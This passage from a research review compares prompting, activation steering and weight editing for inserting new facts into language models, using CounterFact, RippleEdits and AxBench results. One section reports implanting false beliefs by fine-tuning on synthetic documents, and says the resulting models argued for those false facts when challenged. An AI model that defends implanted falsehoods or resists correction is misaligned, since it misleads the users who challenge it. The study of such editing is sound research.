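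On CounterFact, where the new fact contradicts a stored one, REMEDI was ahead in all three models. Besides efficacy, Hernandez, Li and Andreas measured two properties of the text that the model goes on to write. Consistency is its similarity in wording to Wikipedia texts about other subjects that really have the new attribute. Essence compares how the model completes a sentence such as "Miles Davis is" before and after the edit, so it is high if the subject remains recognizably the same. These are the scores for GPT-J on 5,000 edits outside the training set:

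| Method | Efficacy | Consistency | Essence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fact in the prompt | 80.2 | 21.6 | 40.5 |
| REMEDI | 98.2 | 33.6 | 24.8 |
| Different subject | 79.9 | 33.0 | 7.5 |
| ROME | 100 | 43.0 | 27.0 |

The "different subject" test replaces the subject's name with the name of something that really has the new attribute. For example, it replaces Versace with Harrods when the new location is London.

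The 80.2% efficacy in the REMEDI test is low for a prompt. Zheng and colleagues' bare prefix reached 91.0% on reworded questions with the same model and benchmark. The two tests are comparable because in REMEDI's prompt the fact appears in one of CounterFact's rewordings and the question uses the original wording. Some rewordings are awkward. To move Versace's headquarters to London, for instance, the prompt used the wording "is surrounded by London".

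REMEDI had to work from the same awkward sentences, but it had 5,000 training examples to learn from. Its training also rewarded almost exactly what efficacy measures, which is giving the new object a higher probability than the old one. As a result, its edits scored higher on efficacy than GPT-J did with subjects that really had the new attribute. For those subjects, GPT-J rated the new object as more probable only 79.9% of the time.

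Consistency is better evidence for REMEDI because the training didn't target it directly. After a REMEDI edit, GPT-J's text resembled the Wikipedia texts about as much as its text about real examples did (33.6 compared with 33.0). The score was 21.6 when the fact was in the prompt instead.

REMEDI's lower essence score shows that it also changes more about the subject. After an edit that made opera the field of the mathematician Leonhard Euler, GPT-J described a composer born in Venice. With the same fact in the prompt, it still described a mathematician. Failures like this raise the prompt's essence score, but they probably explain only part of the difference, since the prompt worked about four times in five. Some loss of essence is appropriate, because a description of Euler should change if he worked in opera.

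Both methods scored 100% on questions about other subjects, presumably because the test used neither the sentence nor the edit for those questions. The bare prefix scored much lower on them when it stayed in the prompt.

REMEDI's efficacy depended little on what the model already knew. Efficacy was 98.0% when GPT-J had ranked the true object above a false alternative and 98.8% when it had not. The edit still outperformed the prompt in Llama-2-13B, a somewhat larger model, with 98% efficacy compared with 84%.

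Current models probably use a new fact in the prompt reliably. Hernandez, Li and Andreas note that most of their example prompts already worked on GPT-4 without an edit, although they expected subtler failures with more complex prompts. In Jeripity Venkata's test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always repeated a lone false sentence from the prompt, so an edit could improve reliability very little on simple questions.

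### When the prompt disputes the new fact

Scialanga and colleagues compare SAKE with prompting only in cases where someone disputes the new fact. They took two kinds of test prompt from a 2024 paper by Ma and colleagues. In the running example, the first kind contains the answer "guitar", an objection that this can't be right, and a request to rethink. The second contains an assertion that Davis plays the trumpet, a reply that agrees and apologizes for the confusion, and then the question again. The edit passes if the model still answers "guitar".

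The in-context baseline was an "Imagine that" sentence before the test prompt. Scialanga and colleagues also tested ActAdd, an older steering method that adds the difference between the activations from two prompts. Here, one prompt led to the old object and the other to the new one. The table shows how often each method passed over 150 CounterFact edits, in percent:

| Method | GPT-2 XL, objection | GPT-2 XL, objection and apology | Llama-2-7B, objection | Llama-2-7B, objection and apology |
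|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Imagine that" prompt | 4.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| ROME | 33.3 | 14.0 | 1.3 | 23.3 |
| ActAdd | 82.0 | 80.7 | 82.7 | 98.0 |
| SAKE | 98.7 | 98.7 | 92.0 | 98.7 |

For an in-context edit, this test amounts to withdrawing the fact. The prompt first states that Davis plays the guitar and later, more emphatically, that he doesn't. A model that follows its prompt should answer "trumpet", especially after an apology for the earlier answer.

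SAKE changes the final vector after the model has processed the whole objection. The objection can therefore make the edit fail only by taking the prompt outside the scope detector's threshold, or by changing the final vector so much that the map no longer turns it into "guitar". ROME puts the new fact in the weights, but its change acts much earlier, and the objection usually made it fail too. So SAKE's advantage probably comes more from acting late than from any general weakness of facts given as text.

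The doubt tests are also easier to pass than they appear. Cao and colleagues ran them on many variants of MEGA, including some that had failed as edits. One edit at layer 20 of GPT-2 XL produced the new answer to 2.5% of plain questions but passed the first doubt test 82.5% of the time. In Llama-2-7B, an edit to the MLP outputs of layers 15 to 27 produced the new answer to 0.8% of plain questions but passed the second doubt test 60.8% of the time.

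A likely reason is that the test prompts contain the new object. An edit too weak to make the model produce "guitar" on its own may still be strong enough to make the model copy it from the prompt. The edit does seem to need some strength, because edits at the first layer of GPT-2 XL had practically no effect and passed the two tests at most 6.7% and 0% of the time. IKE, which edits in context, did about as poorly on the same edits, at 6% and 1%, so an in-context edit worked about as well as no edit once the prompt disputed the fact.

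A larger model and a better prompt don't remove this weakness. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested 24 false facts on Llama 3.3 70B, such as "people usually bake cakes at 450 °F". For each fact, the paper used the most effective of 20 persuasive system prompts written by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The prompts worked well on ordinary questions, but Llama often stopped answering in line with the fact when told to reason from first principles, or when another model argued against it for four turns. AlphaEdit, the weight-editing method, also failed these tests. Only fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents produced answers that mostly held, except for some of the least plausible facts.

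Slocum and colleagues didn't test an activation edit, so their results don't show whether SAKE's resistance would extend to a long argument, which would be a harder test than a single question. SAKE changes the vector from which the model predicts its next word, but it doesn't give the model any reasons it could use to defend the new answer.

Resistance to correction is useful only if the new fact is true. Scialanga and colleagues consider a company that updates a customer-service chatbot and doesn't want customers to talk it out of the new information. But all 24 facts in *Believe It or Not* were false, so the models should have abandoned them when challenged. The fine-tuned models often tried to convince the challenger instead.

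An edit can also become outdated. When Zhao and Wu kept both an old and a revised version of a fact in TASK Memory, its steering vectors lowered accuracy on the revised facts by 28.7 points in Llama-3.1-8B, because the two versions' vectors pushed the model towards different answers. Removing the old note and its vectors together reduced the rate of outdated answers from 48% to zero.

### Ordinary questions and specificity

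Scialanga and colleagues tested SAKE on 2,000 CounterFact edits. It gave the new answer 97% of the time on GPT-2 XL and 98% on Llama-2-7B, and 85% and 82% when the question was reworded. These are good results, but the paper compares them only with ROME, MEMIT and ActAdd. It doesn't report the in-context baseline on ordinary questions.

Cao and colleagues supply the missing comparison by testing IKE, SAKE and MEGA on the same 120 edits. The table gives efficacy, generality and specificity in percent:

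| Method | GPT-2 XL | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| IKE | 99 / 70 / 17 | 100 / 89 / 34 |
| ROME | 100 / 80 / 86 | 100 / 81 / 91 |
| SAKE | 99 / 85 / 83 | 98 / 83 / 84 |
| MEGA | 99 / 93 / 87 | 99 / 91 / 89 |

IKE changed the target answer as reliably as the activation edits did. On Llama-2-7B it also handled rewordings better than SAKE and almost as well as MEGA. Its weakness was specificity, because it often changed answers that should have stayed the same.

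IKE scored much higher on specificity in the tests by Zheng and colleagues and by Youssef and colleagues than in those by Cao and colleagues, who used a library's default version with 16 demonstrations, half as many as in the full method. The models also differ, and the papers may score specificity differently, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the shorter prompt.

The high specificity of SAKE and MEGA comes mostly from the scope detector. Cao and colleagues tried eight variants of the edit on Llama-2-7B, using different layers and components, and specificity was 88.8% for all eight, including one that never produced the new answer to a plain question. Scialanga and colleagues left specificity out of their comparison of SAKE's map with a simpler shift because both used the same detector.

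IKE had no detector, so the model had to infer from the demonstrations when to ignore the new fact. But a detector can just as easily control whether a fact is added to the prompt, as LightEdit's selector does. The table therefore compares an edit that has a detector with a prompt that lacks one, so the gap in specificity doesn't show that activations are a better place for the fact.

How well activation edits work on reworded questions also depends on extra preparation. ActAdd uses only one pair of prompts per edit, about as little text as an in-context edit needs. With SAKE's scope detector added, ActAdd gave the new answer to 85% of the original questions on GPT-2 XL and 90% on Llama-2-7B, but to only 30% and 34% of the reworded ones. IKE scored 70% and 89% on reworded questions. The two experiments used different numbers of edits, but that probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

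SAKE does better with more rewordings, and needed about 50 per edit to reach 92% efficacy and 84% generality. More rewordings alone aren't enough, since SAKE handled rewordings far worse with a simple shift than with its full map. An activation edit seems to need both varied prompts and a well-fitted map to handle rewordings as well as a prompt does.

### Newer models, with a detector for the prompt

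Zhao and Wu ran a version of the fairer comparison on Qwen3-8B. They stored 300 CounterFact facts as text notes and used a keyword search to find two candidates for each question. The model saw both candidates in one condition and only notes that passed a relevance check in another. The check compares the model's activations on the question with a stored pattern for the note's subject. A third condition added the vectors that push the model to use a relevant note.

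| Condition | New answer to reworded questions | Unrelated answers preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Both retrieved notes | 83.3% | 64.9% |
| Only notes that pass the check | 82.2% | 96.9% |
| Notes that pass, with vectors | 89.3% | 96.9% |

The check removed most of the errors on unrelated questions and lowered the success rate by about 1 point. The check uses the model's activations but doesn't change them, so the new fact still reaches the model only as text. With 3,000 notes, plain keyword search preserved 56.3% of unrelated answers, while the version with the check and the vectors preserved over 91%.

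The vectors made a larger difference when the note was in the prompt for every question, relevant or not. On Qwen3-8B, they raised the share of reworded questions for which the model gave the new answer from 88.2% to 96.7%. They also reduced how often the model applied the note to the wrong subject, from 39.2% to 7.5%.

The other models, which had 8 to 27 billion weights, also benefited. For each model, Zhao and Wu looked at the questions to which it gave the old answer without a note. With only the note, the models still gave the old answer to between 4.9% and 46.3% of these questions, depending on the model and dataset. Adding the vectors lowered the rate to at most 1.5%. So open models of this size can still fail to use a fact in the prompt, although the largest commercial models rarely do.

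Zhao and Wu trained a separate pair of vectors for every note, but most of the effect is a general push to use or ignore the note that doesn't depend on which note it is. When they averaged the vectors over all 300 notes and applied the same pair everywhere, with the relevance check still choosing between the two, the combined score was 0.909, compared with 0.919 for the separate vectors. The difference was not statistically significant.

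Combining methods doesn't always help. When Zhao and Wu added a ROME-style weight edit to the note, 96.8% of reworded questions got the new answer, but only 50.4% of unrelated answers stayed the same, compared with 67.8% for the note alone and 94.8% for the weight edit alone. The note and the edit both pushed the model towards the new object, even for other subjects.

None of this shows that an activation vector can replace the note. In Jumle's test, a steering vector alone rarely carried a fact. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) offers an explanation. A fact in the prompt stays at positions that attention can reach, so the model can look it up in whatever way the question requires. A stored shift gives attention nothing to look up, and a model with fixed weights has never learned to extract facts from one. According to the same paper, a memory that also works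 by adding vectors can carry facts if it is trained together with the model.

This explanation applies less clearly to edits at the subject's name. REMEDI changes a vector from which the model normally retrieves facts, and later tokens can attend to the changed vector. Zhao and Wu didn't include REMEDI, SAKE or MEGA as baselines, so their results don't show whether those edits would still beat a plain prompt on newer models.

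### Steering towards a concept

Most activation steering is meant to change the topic or style of a text, and prompting has done much better at that. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a method brings a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into a model's answers to ordinary instructions. It uses 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. A judge model gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

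For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote an instruction for each concept. In a later replication, *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), these instructions averaged 93 tokens and scored 1.079 on Gemma-2-9B, almost the same as the original score.

The steering methods had more help than the prompts did. Most of them could learn from 144 examples per concept, and Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 strengths for each concept, using half of the test instructions. Prompting still had the highest average. The table gives the mean over the two layers of each model:

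| Method | How it works | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds a written instruction | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Learns a low-rank change to hidden vectors | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA | Trains small additions to the weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction that both detects and adds the concept | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| DiffMean | Adds the difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.24 | 0.24 |
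| Sparse autoencoder | Adds a direction found without labelled examples | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting worked far better on the larger model than on the smaller one, while most of the other methods performed about the same on both. LoReFT matched prompting on Gemma-2-2B. Wu and colleagues classify it as a fine-tuning baseline rather than a steering method, although it also works by changing hidden vectors. The simpler methods failed at controlling the model's output but could still recognize concepts. DiffMean was slightly better than prompting at detecting whether a text contained a concept.

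These results don't transfer directly to facts, because a sentence saying that Miles Davis played the guitar contradicts what the model has stored, while an instruction to mention a bridge does not. The Gemma models were also trained to follow instructions. The older fact-editing comparisons used GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, which were trained only to continue text, and this puts prompting at a disadvantage in those comparisons.

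The choice of concepts has also drawn criticism. Wu and colleagues took them from automatic labels for the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to describe each activation vector as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels often describe particular words and miss broader ideas, which may partly explain why this method did so badly. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that the concepts are often very specific and that the test instructions are a general sample rather than questions designed for each concept.

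*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) nearly tripled the autoencoder's score on Gemma-2-9B by selecting features according to their effect on the model's output. With this change, the autoencoder scored highest among the methods that steer through activations at layer 31, and reached 90.7% of the best such method's score at layer 20. If the best method at layer 20 was still ReFT-r1, with its original score of 0.63, the autoencoder scored about 0.57 there, roughly half the score for prompting.

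Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels on sparse autoencoder features with tags that Stack Exchange users had chosen. They ran forum posts through Gemma-2-9B, matched each feature to the tag, such as "baseball", that best predicted when it was active, and kept the 50 best matches after filtering. Features for several forums then steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. This contradicts the claim that sparse autoencoders are inherently poor at steering, since much of the original failure came from bad labels and poorly chosen features.

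Jørgensen and Hansen's paper doesn't overturn the result for prompting. They claim in the subtitle that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, but in the text they describe them as "still not fully competitive with prompting". Scores for prompting rose too, probably because the new labels were simpler. The simpler labels also make the tie with LoRA less impressive, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench and didn't rerun it on the easier concepts. They also chose the features first and then tested concepts that fitted them. A user who starts with a concept may find that no feature fits it well. They did not manage to steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

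The selected features came close to prompting on the rating for including the concept, so the remaining gap was mostly in fluency and in following the instruction. When a "China" feature was strengthened, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The judge gave the answer full marks for including the concept and none for following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen describe this kind of steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products. They also point out that such a test favors prompting, because developers train these models to respond to prompts.

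## Which method carries the new fact to its consequences?

If Miles Davis had played the guitar, his instrument would have belonged to the string family, and the leader of the band on *Kind of Blue* would have been a guitarist. A model that answers "guitar" to the direct question can still get both of these wrong. Cohen and colleagues call these further changes the ripple effects of an edit. They include every fact that a model would have to add, change or drop to be consistent with the edit, and the number of them is the edit's severity. Moving Rome to France is a severe edit because it also changes the country of the Colosseum and the language people speak in Rome. Giving the musician Prince another sibling affects far fewer facts.

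### Six tests for one edit

Cohen and colleagues built the RippleEdits benchmark from the public database Wikidata to measure these effects. It has 2,000 edits based on recently added facts, 1,000 about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 about subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. The papers on activation edits use the last group, called Popular. Popular's edits are false, but the new object is always of the right type, so one city replaces another as a capital. Each edit comes with about 26 questions, all within two steps of the edit's subject or object.

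The paper's worked example makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince:

| Test | Question after the edit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
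| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Preservation | Who is a sibling of Prince, other than Nicholas Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

Both compositionality tests require a chain of two facts, but the edited fact comes at a different point in each:

$$\text{I: } (s, r, o^*),\ (o^*, r', z) \qquad\qquad \text{II: } (s', r', s),\ (s, r, o^*)$$

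In compositionality I, the model starts from Prince, reaches his new sibling and then recalls something about that sibling. In compositionality II, the question doesn't name Prince, so the model has to work out that he is the founder of Paisley Park Records before it can use the edit. A sentence in the prompt is available to the model whatever the question, but an activation edit may not be applied when the name is missing. REMEDI and the relation map act on the subject's name, so they can't be used here. SAKE and MEGA don't need the name, but their scope detector has to recognize that the question concerns the edit.

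It isn't always clear what should follow from an edit. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, the edit makes Carminowe Prince's sibling, and Prince's mother should stay the same. But one of their hand-written rules gives siblings the same mother, which would make Carminowe's mother Prince's as well. Scialanga and colleagues also report some inconsistencies in the dataset, so even a perfect method might not score 100%.

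### The "Imagine that" prompt against ROME

Averaged over the three subsets, the "Imagine that" prompt beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on LLaMA-7B. On the random edits, the prompt averaged 81.0% on GPT-NeoX and 82.5% on LLaMA, compared with 58.3% and 48.7% for ROME. Some of the largest differences were on the Popular subset, where LLaMA scored 57.2% with the prompt and 22.0% with ROME on logical generalization, and 78.0% with the prompt and 20.6% with ROME on relation specificity.

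For recent facts on GPT-NeoX, however, the prompt scored lower than ROME on compositionality I (29.0% against 54.3%). Prompting also did poorly on logical generalization with GPT-3, the largest model in the study, scoring 31.0% on popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest that edits to popular subjects are harder to carry through because more facts depend on those subjects.

When the prompt failed, the model often abstained, with answers such as "unknown" or "a mystery". Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures for each method and model into three groups. In LLaMA, 71% of the prompt's failures were abstentions, compared with 45% of ROME's. Another 18% of the prompt's failures were wrong objects or unrelated text, compared with 34.5% of ROME's. GPT-NeoX showed the same pattern, but GPT-2 did not. Abstaining is safer than inventing an answer, and it may be a reasonable response to "Imagine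 that", since an imaginary change leaves a lot unspecified. GPT-3 abstained on logical generalization questions much more often than LLaMA (49% compared with 28% in a sample of 100), which may explain its low score there.

These scores cover only successful edits and questions about facts the model already knew. Cohen and colleagues applied this filter to each method separately, so the scores for the prompt and ROME may cover somewhat different edits. If one method succeeded mainly on easy edits, its score would be too high.

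ROME and the other two editing methods in the study, MEMIT and MEND, all change a model's weights. The study is therefore good evidence that prompting carries a new fact to more of its consequences than those weight edits do, but it did not test any activation edits.

### Activation edits on the Popular subset

Scialanga and colleagues tested SAKE on 885 Popular edits. They left out logical generalization and preservation. The table gives scores in percent for GPT-2 XL and then Llama-2-7B:

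| Method | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Aliasing | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 38.6 / 27.5 | 16.7 / 8.3 | 52.0 / 47.7 | 39.4 / 29.9 |
| MEMIT | 2.5 / 5.8 | 2.0 / 9.3 | 7.2 / 42.4 | 3.8 / 24.5 |
| ActAdd | 26.6 / 9.6 | 29.2 / 18.1 | 42.1 / 47.7 | 50.7 / 59.4 |
| SAKE | 50.0 / 44.3 | 33.3 / 27.6 | 54.6 / 53.3 | 58.4 / 56.9 |

SAKE scored highest in every column except relation specificity on Llama-2-7B, where ActAdd scored slightly higher. MEMIT's results look worse than they should because all its edits were applied at once, while the other methods made one edit at a time. The paper includes an in-context baseline for the doubt tests but not for these questions.

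SAKE fitted its map partly to generated prompts about the new fact's consequences, so it learned some of them from prompted runs of the model and didn't have to derive them from the edited fact alone.

Scialanga and colleagues also gave MEMIT, which edits the model's weights, ten of the generated consequences as additional edits, but it still did worse than ROME on both compositionality tests in both models. Replacing SAKE's fitted map with a simple shift between the two averages lowered compositionality I by only 2 points on GPT-2 XL, but by 23.5 points on Llama-2-7B, from 44.3% to 20.8%.

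Scialanga and colleagues list reverse relations as a limitation of SAKE. In the Prince example, a reverse question would ask for Carminowe's sibling. Prompting does not have this limitation in principle, because the sentence in the prompt contains both names.

Cao and colleagues did include a prompting method, IKE, when they tested MEGA on 120 Popular edits. These are their scores in percent, again for GPT-2 XL and then Llama-2-7B:

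| Method | Direct question | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Aliasing | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 96 / 93 | 9 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 5 | 39 / 86 |
| ROME | 96 / 99 | 22 / 20 | 0 / 4 | 53 / 73 | 27 / 53 |
| SAKE | 45 / 47 | 60 / 13 | 35 / 24 | 70 / 63 | 38 / 48 |
| MEGA | 80 / 82 | 28 / 7 | 45 / 25 | 64 / 64 | 32 / 33 |

IKE nearly always gave the new answer to the direct question but almost never applied it to the fact's consequences. The activation edits, MEGA and SAKE, did much better on compositionality II and aliasing, though MEGA was only 1 point ahead of IKE on compositionality I in Llama-2-7B. ROME had the highest overall average on that model, 50%, compared with 42% for MEGA and 39% for SAKE.

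SAKE scored 44% on compositionality I with Llama-2-7B in Scialanga and colleagues' paper, but 13% in Cao and colleagues'. This may be because Scialanga and colleagues generated about 50 consequences per edit for this model, while Cao and colleagues describe using 10. For GPT-2 XL, both papers describe using 10, and their SAKE scores on the two compositionality tests were fairly similar. If the number of consequences explains the gap, SAKE's success with consequences depends heavily on how many someone supplies in advance.

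Some of the scores in Cao and colleagues' table are also less reliable than they look. SAKE scored higher on aliases than on the direct question, although an alias question is the same question with another name for the subject. In the paper's detailed results for GPT-2 XL, one variant of the edit never gave the new answer to a direct question but scored 93.8% on aliases. The aliasing scores must therefore come from a different selection of edits or a looser rule for success. Every compositionality II score in those detailed results is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that each is based on only about 20 questions. MEGA's lead over SAKE on that test, 45% to 35%, would then be a difference of two questions.

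### Why prompting comes first in one study and near last in the other

Both studies applied ROME to GPT-2 XL, so its scores give a rough idea of how much the tests differ. In Cohen and colleagues' study, ROME scored about 38% on each compositionality test, averaged over the three subsets, and every method scored at least 86.8% on aliases. In Cao and colleagues' later study, ROME scored 22% and 0% on the compositionality tests and 53% on aliases. Something about the later study must have lowered scores in general. That could explain IKE's zeros on compositionality II, where no weight edit scored above 4%, but not its 1% and 5% on aliases, where ROME scored 53% and 73% under the same conditions.

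Cohen and colleagues' filter raises scores, but probably not by enough to explain the conflict. For LLaMA, 87% of the questions in the Popular subset passed the filter. If a method answered 80% of those correctly and failed all the rest, its score without the filter would still be about 70%. The filter may have removed a larger share of the compositionality questions than of the others, because compositionality questions depend on two facts. Excluding failed edits can't make much difference for IKE, which succeeded on at least 93% of direct questions.

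The choice of model explains part of the gap. Cohen and colleagues left the prompt out of their GPT-2 XL results because so few edits qualified, which makes a poor result for prompting on that model unsurprising. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *RIPPLECOT*, tested the plain "Imagine that" prompt, which they call IKE although it has none of IKE's demonstrations. On RippleEdits, the prompt scored 26.1% to ROME's 48.4% on GPT-J, but 82.0% to ROME's 68.7% on Vicuna-7B, a chat model built from LLaMA. A weak model probably doesn't explain IKE's failure on Llama-2-7B, though, because that model is the successor to the LLaMA model on which Cohen and colleagues' prompt did so well.

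The wording of the prompt is a more promising explanation. "Imagine that" comes with no demonstrations, while IKE's retain demonstrations train the model, within the prompt, to ignore a new fact when the question names someone else. "Prince Roger Nelson" and "the founder of Paisley Park Records" both look like someone else, so the demonstrations that keep the model answering that Louis Armstrong played the trumpet might also keep it from applying the new fact to Prince under another name. IKE's 86% on relation specificity in Llama-2-7B, the highest score in that column, fits this explanation. But on CounterFact, the same version of IKE often made the opposite error and changed answers about other subjects. An experimenter could test this by removing the retain demonstrations and asking the alias questions again.

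Cao and colleagues chose 26 edits with questions for both compositionality tests, 47 with questions for only the first and 47 with questions for only the second. This selection makes their average depend more on hard edits, and the small sample makes each score less certain. But sampling can have only a limited effect on the scores for individual tests, and it doesn't explain why a model that gives the new answer to 93% of direct questions would give it to 5% of questions that use an alias.

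Part of the conflict therefore remains unexplained. Testing the "Imagine that" prompt and an activation edit on the same questions with the same filter would help, but none of these papers does this. Until someone does, Cao and colleagues' result is evidence against one version of IKE on two older models, not against prompting in general.

### Writing out the steps

A two-step question becomes easier if the model writes down the first answer before it looks for the second. Zhao and colleagues use this idea, known as chain-of-thought prompting, in a method called RippleCoT. Each demonstration contains a new fact, a question, a "thought" and an answer. For the running example, one might read:

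> New fact: Miles Davis plays the guitar. Question: To which family does the instrument of Miles Davis belong? Thought: Miles Davis plays the guitar. The guitar is a string instrument. Answer: strings.

The standard prompt has five demonstrations, chosen for the similarity of their questions to the one the model has to answer. Zhao and colleagues tested it on RippleEdits, mainly the Popular subset, and on MQuAKE-CF, a set of questions that take two to four steps. Accuracy is in percent:

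| Method | GPT-J, MQuAKE-CF | GPT-J, RippleEdits | Vicuna-7B, MQuAKE-CF | Vicuna-7B, RippleEdits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 18.1 | 48.4 | 12.2 | 68.7 |
| "Imagine that" | 67.2 | 26.1 | 20.6 | 82.0 |
| "Think step by step" | 59.3 | 30.2 | 20.0 | 43.2 |
| RippleCoT | 81.7 | 47.5 | 87.3 | 89.8 |

The demonstrations matter much more than the instruction to reason. "Think step by step" did worse than the plain prompt in three of these four comparisons, probably because small models of that period couldn't break the question into steps. RippleCoT helped in all four, although on RippleEdits in GPT-J it only matched ROME. Its accuracy on MQuAKE-CF also barely fell as questions required more steps. In GPT-J, it scored 80.2% on two-step questions and 79.2% on four-step ones, while ROME fell from 33.8% to 11.4%.

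Two features of the test make these scores easier to reach. Zhao and colleagues asked each MQuAKE question in three ways and gave credit if any of the three answers was right. When a question depended on several edited facts, the prompt could also supply all of them. In one example, the prompt includes the edited facts that Lou Pearlman is a citizen of India and that the capital of India is Taloga, and the model is asked for the capital of his country. It can answer by combining these two facts, without using any fact stored in its weights.

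RippleCoT's worked examples help stronger models less. When asked to think step by step without worked examples, GPT-4o scored 79.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 75.8%. RippleCoT raised these scores to 87.9% and 85.2%, a much smaller gain than on Vicuna-7B. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024. Current models probably benefit even less from the examples, because developers train them to reason at length before they answer.

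An edited model could, in principle, write out its steps too. If an edit to Miles Davis's vector makes the model write "guitar" in its reasoning, every later token can attend to that word just as if it had been in the prompt. With SAKE, the detector would need to switch on at the right moment in the middle of the answer. Written reasoning may therefore help edited models as well as prompted ones, but none of the papers on REMEDI, SAKE and MEGA tests it with editing.

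### Working out the consequences in advance

A more recent study, *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gives every method a list of consequences along with the edit. It uses logical rules to find facts that should change and collects others that should stay the same. For example, if the US president changes from Biden to Trump, the first lady becomes Melania Trump and the capital is still Washington. The study's own method, JNO, plans all these changes together before it alters the weights, and it rejects edits that look likely to fail.

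They compared JNO with SAKE and eight weight-editing methods on 839 Popular edits. These are some of the results for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, in percent, with the two compositionality tests combined:

| Method | Logical generalization | Compositionality | Aliasing | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 53.8 | 37.3 | 58.2 | 36.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 60.5 | 43.2 | 62.6 | 55.7 |
| SAKE | 62.5 | 49.3 | 66.4 | 58.7 |
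| JNO | 72.1 | 58.2 | 73.3 | 72.4 |

SAKE does better than the older weight edits but worse than JNO, which also beat it on all four measures in the other two models. JNO's lead doesn't come mainly from refusing edits. It refused under 4% of them, the refused edits still counted in its scores, and a version that accepted every edit scored 52.5% on compositionality.

This setup mainly measures how well a method stores consequences that have already been worked out. The list of consequences did not include the evaluation questions, but the rules that produced the list cover similar relations. Huang and colleagues include no prompting baseline. A fair one would put the same list into the prompt. Prompting would probably do well, because the model could read many of the answers there.

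### Euler in Venice: inference or association?

An edit can also change facts that don't follow from it. When REMEDI made opera the field of Leonhard Euler, who was Swiss, GPT-J also generated text in which he was born in Venice and educated in Rome. Hernandez, Li and Andreas acknowledge that this loses some of Euler's identity, but they also consider it a strength because the output reflects correlations between facts, in this case that opera has closer ties to Italy than to Switzerland.

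Association explains this better than inference does. A career in opera implies that Euler knew something about music, but not that he was born anywhere other than Basel. Venice would be a sensible guess for an unknown opera composer, but the model may already have learned Euler's birthplace. The change is therefore an error, and would count as one under the relation specificity test in RippleEdits. The prompt avoided this error only because GPT-J didn't use the new fact.

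In another of their examples, both methods succeed in placing the Kingdom of the Netherlands in Antarctica. After the REMEDI edit, GPT-J called it the world's third-largest country by land area, which may reflect the size of Antarctica. With the fact in the prompt, GPT-J called it the only state with a permanent population there, which more or less follows from putting an inhabited country on a continent without one. A single pair of outputs can't establish a general difference, and GPT-J may have reached the second answer by association too.

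Weight edits also seem to spread in ways that have little to do with logic. Huang and colleagues applied five of them to GPT-J without the list of consequences. On average, the model gave the new answer for 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, but it also lost 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* that an edit mainly damages facts the model represents in a similar way, whether or not they are logically related. Their results support this only weakly. In one test with 50 ROME edits, the model's predictions worsened about as much for facts with no link to the edits in a graph linking similar facts as for the closest ones.

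Some of the RippleEdits tests are better than others at distinguishing inference from association. A model can pass compositionality I by association alone. If an edit pushes its activations towards "guitar", words such as "strings" become more likely whatever the question. Compositionality II is harder to pass this way, because nothing in a model's training connects Paisley Park Records with Nicholas Carminowe. The model has to connect them through Prince, unless someone has supplied that consequence in advance, as SAKE's generated prompts might. On the Popular subset, GPT-3 scored 65.6% on this test with the "Imagine that" prompt. The best score for an activation edit is MEGA's 45% on GPT-2 XL, a model with less than a hundredth as many weights, so the gap is weak evidence about which method is better.

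## Does a fact in the prompt change the model's representation of the subject?

In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the guitar. Miles Davis plays the", the second "Davis" comes after the false statement and can attend to it. The statement could change the model's representation of the subject, much as an activation edit does. It could also leave that representation mostly unchanged, while attention heads at the end of the prompt copy "guitar" directly from the first sentence. Both would produce the same answer, so experimenters have to look inside the model to tell them apart. The evidence, mostly from older models, favors direct copying, although the statement seems to have some effect on the subject representation too.

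### Reading the subject's vector with a relation map

A relation map approximates how the model gets from subject to object, so it can also show which object a given vector points to. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues call this use of the map the attribute lens. They take a hidden vector **h** from any token and layer, apply the map for one relation, and convert the result into word probabilities with the model's own final step, D:

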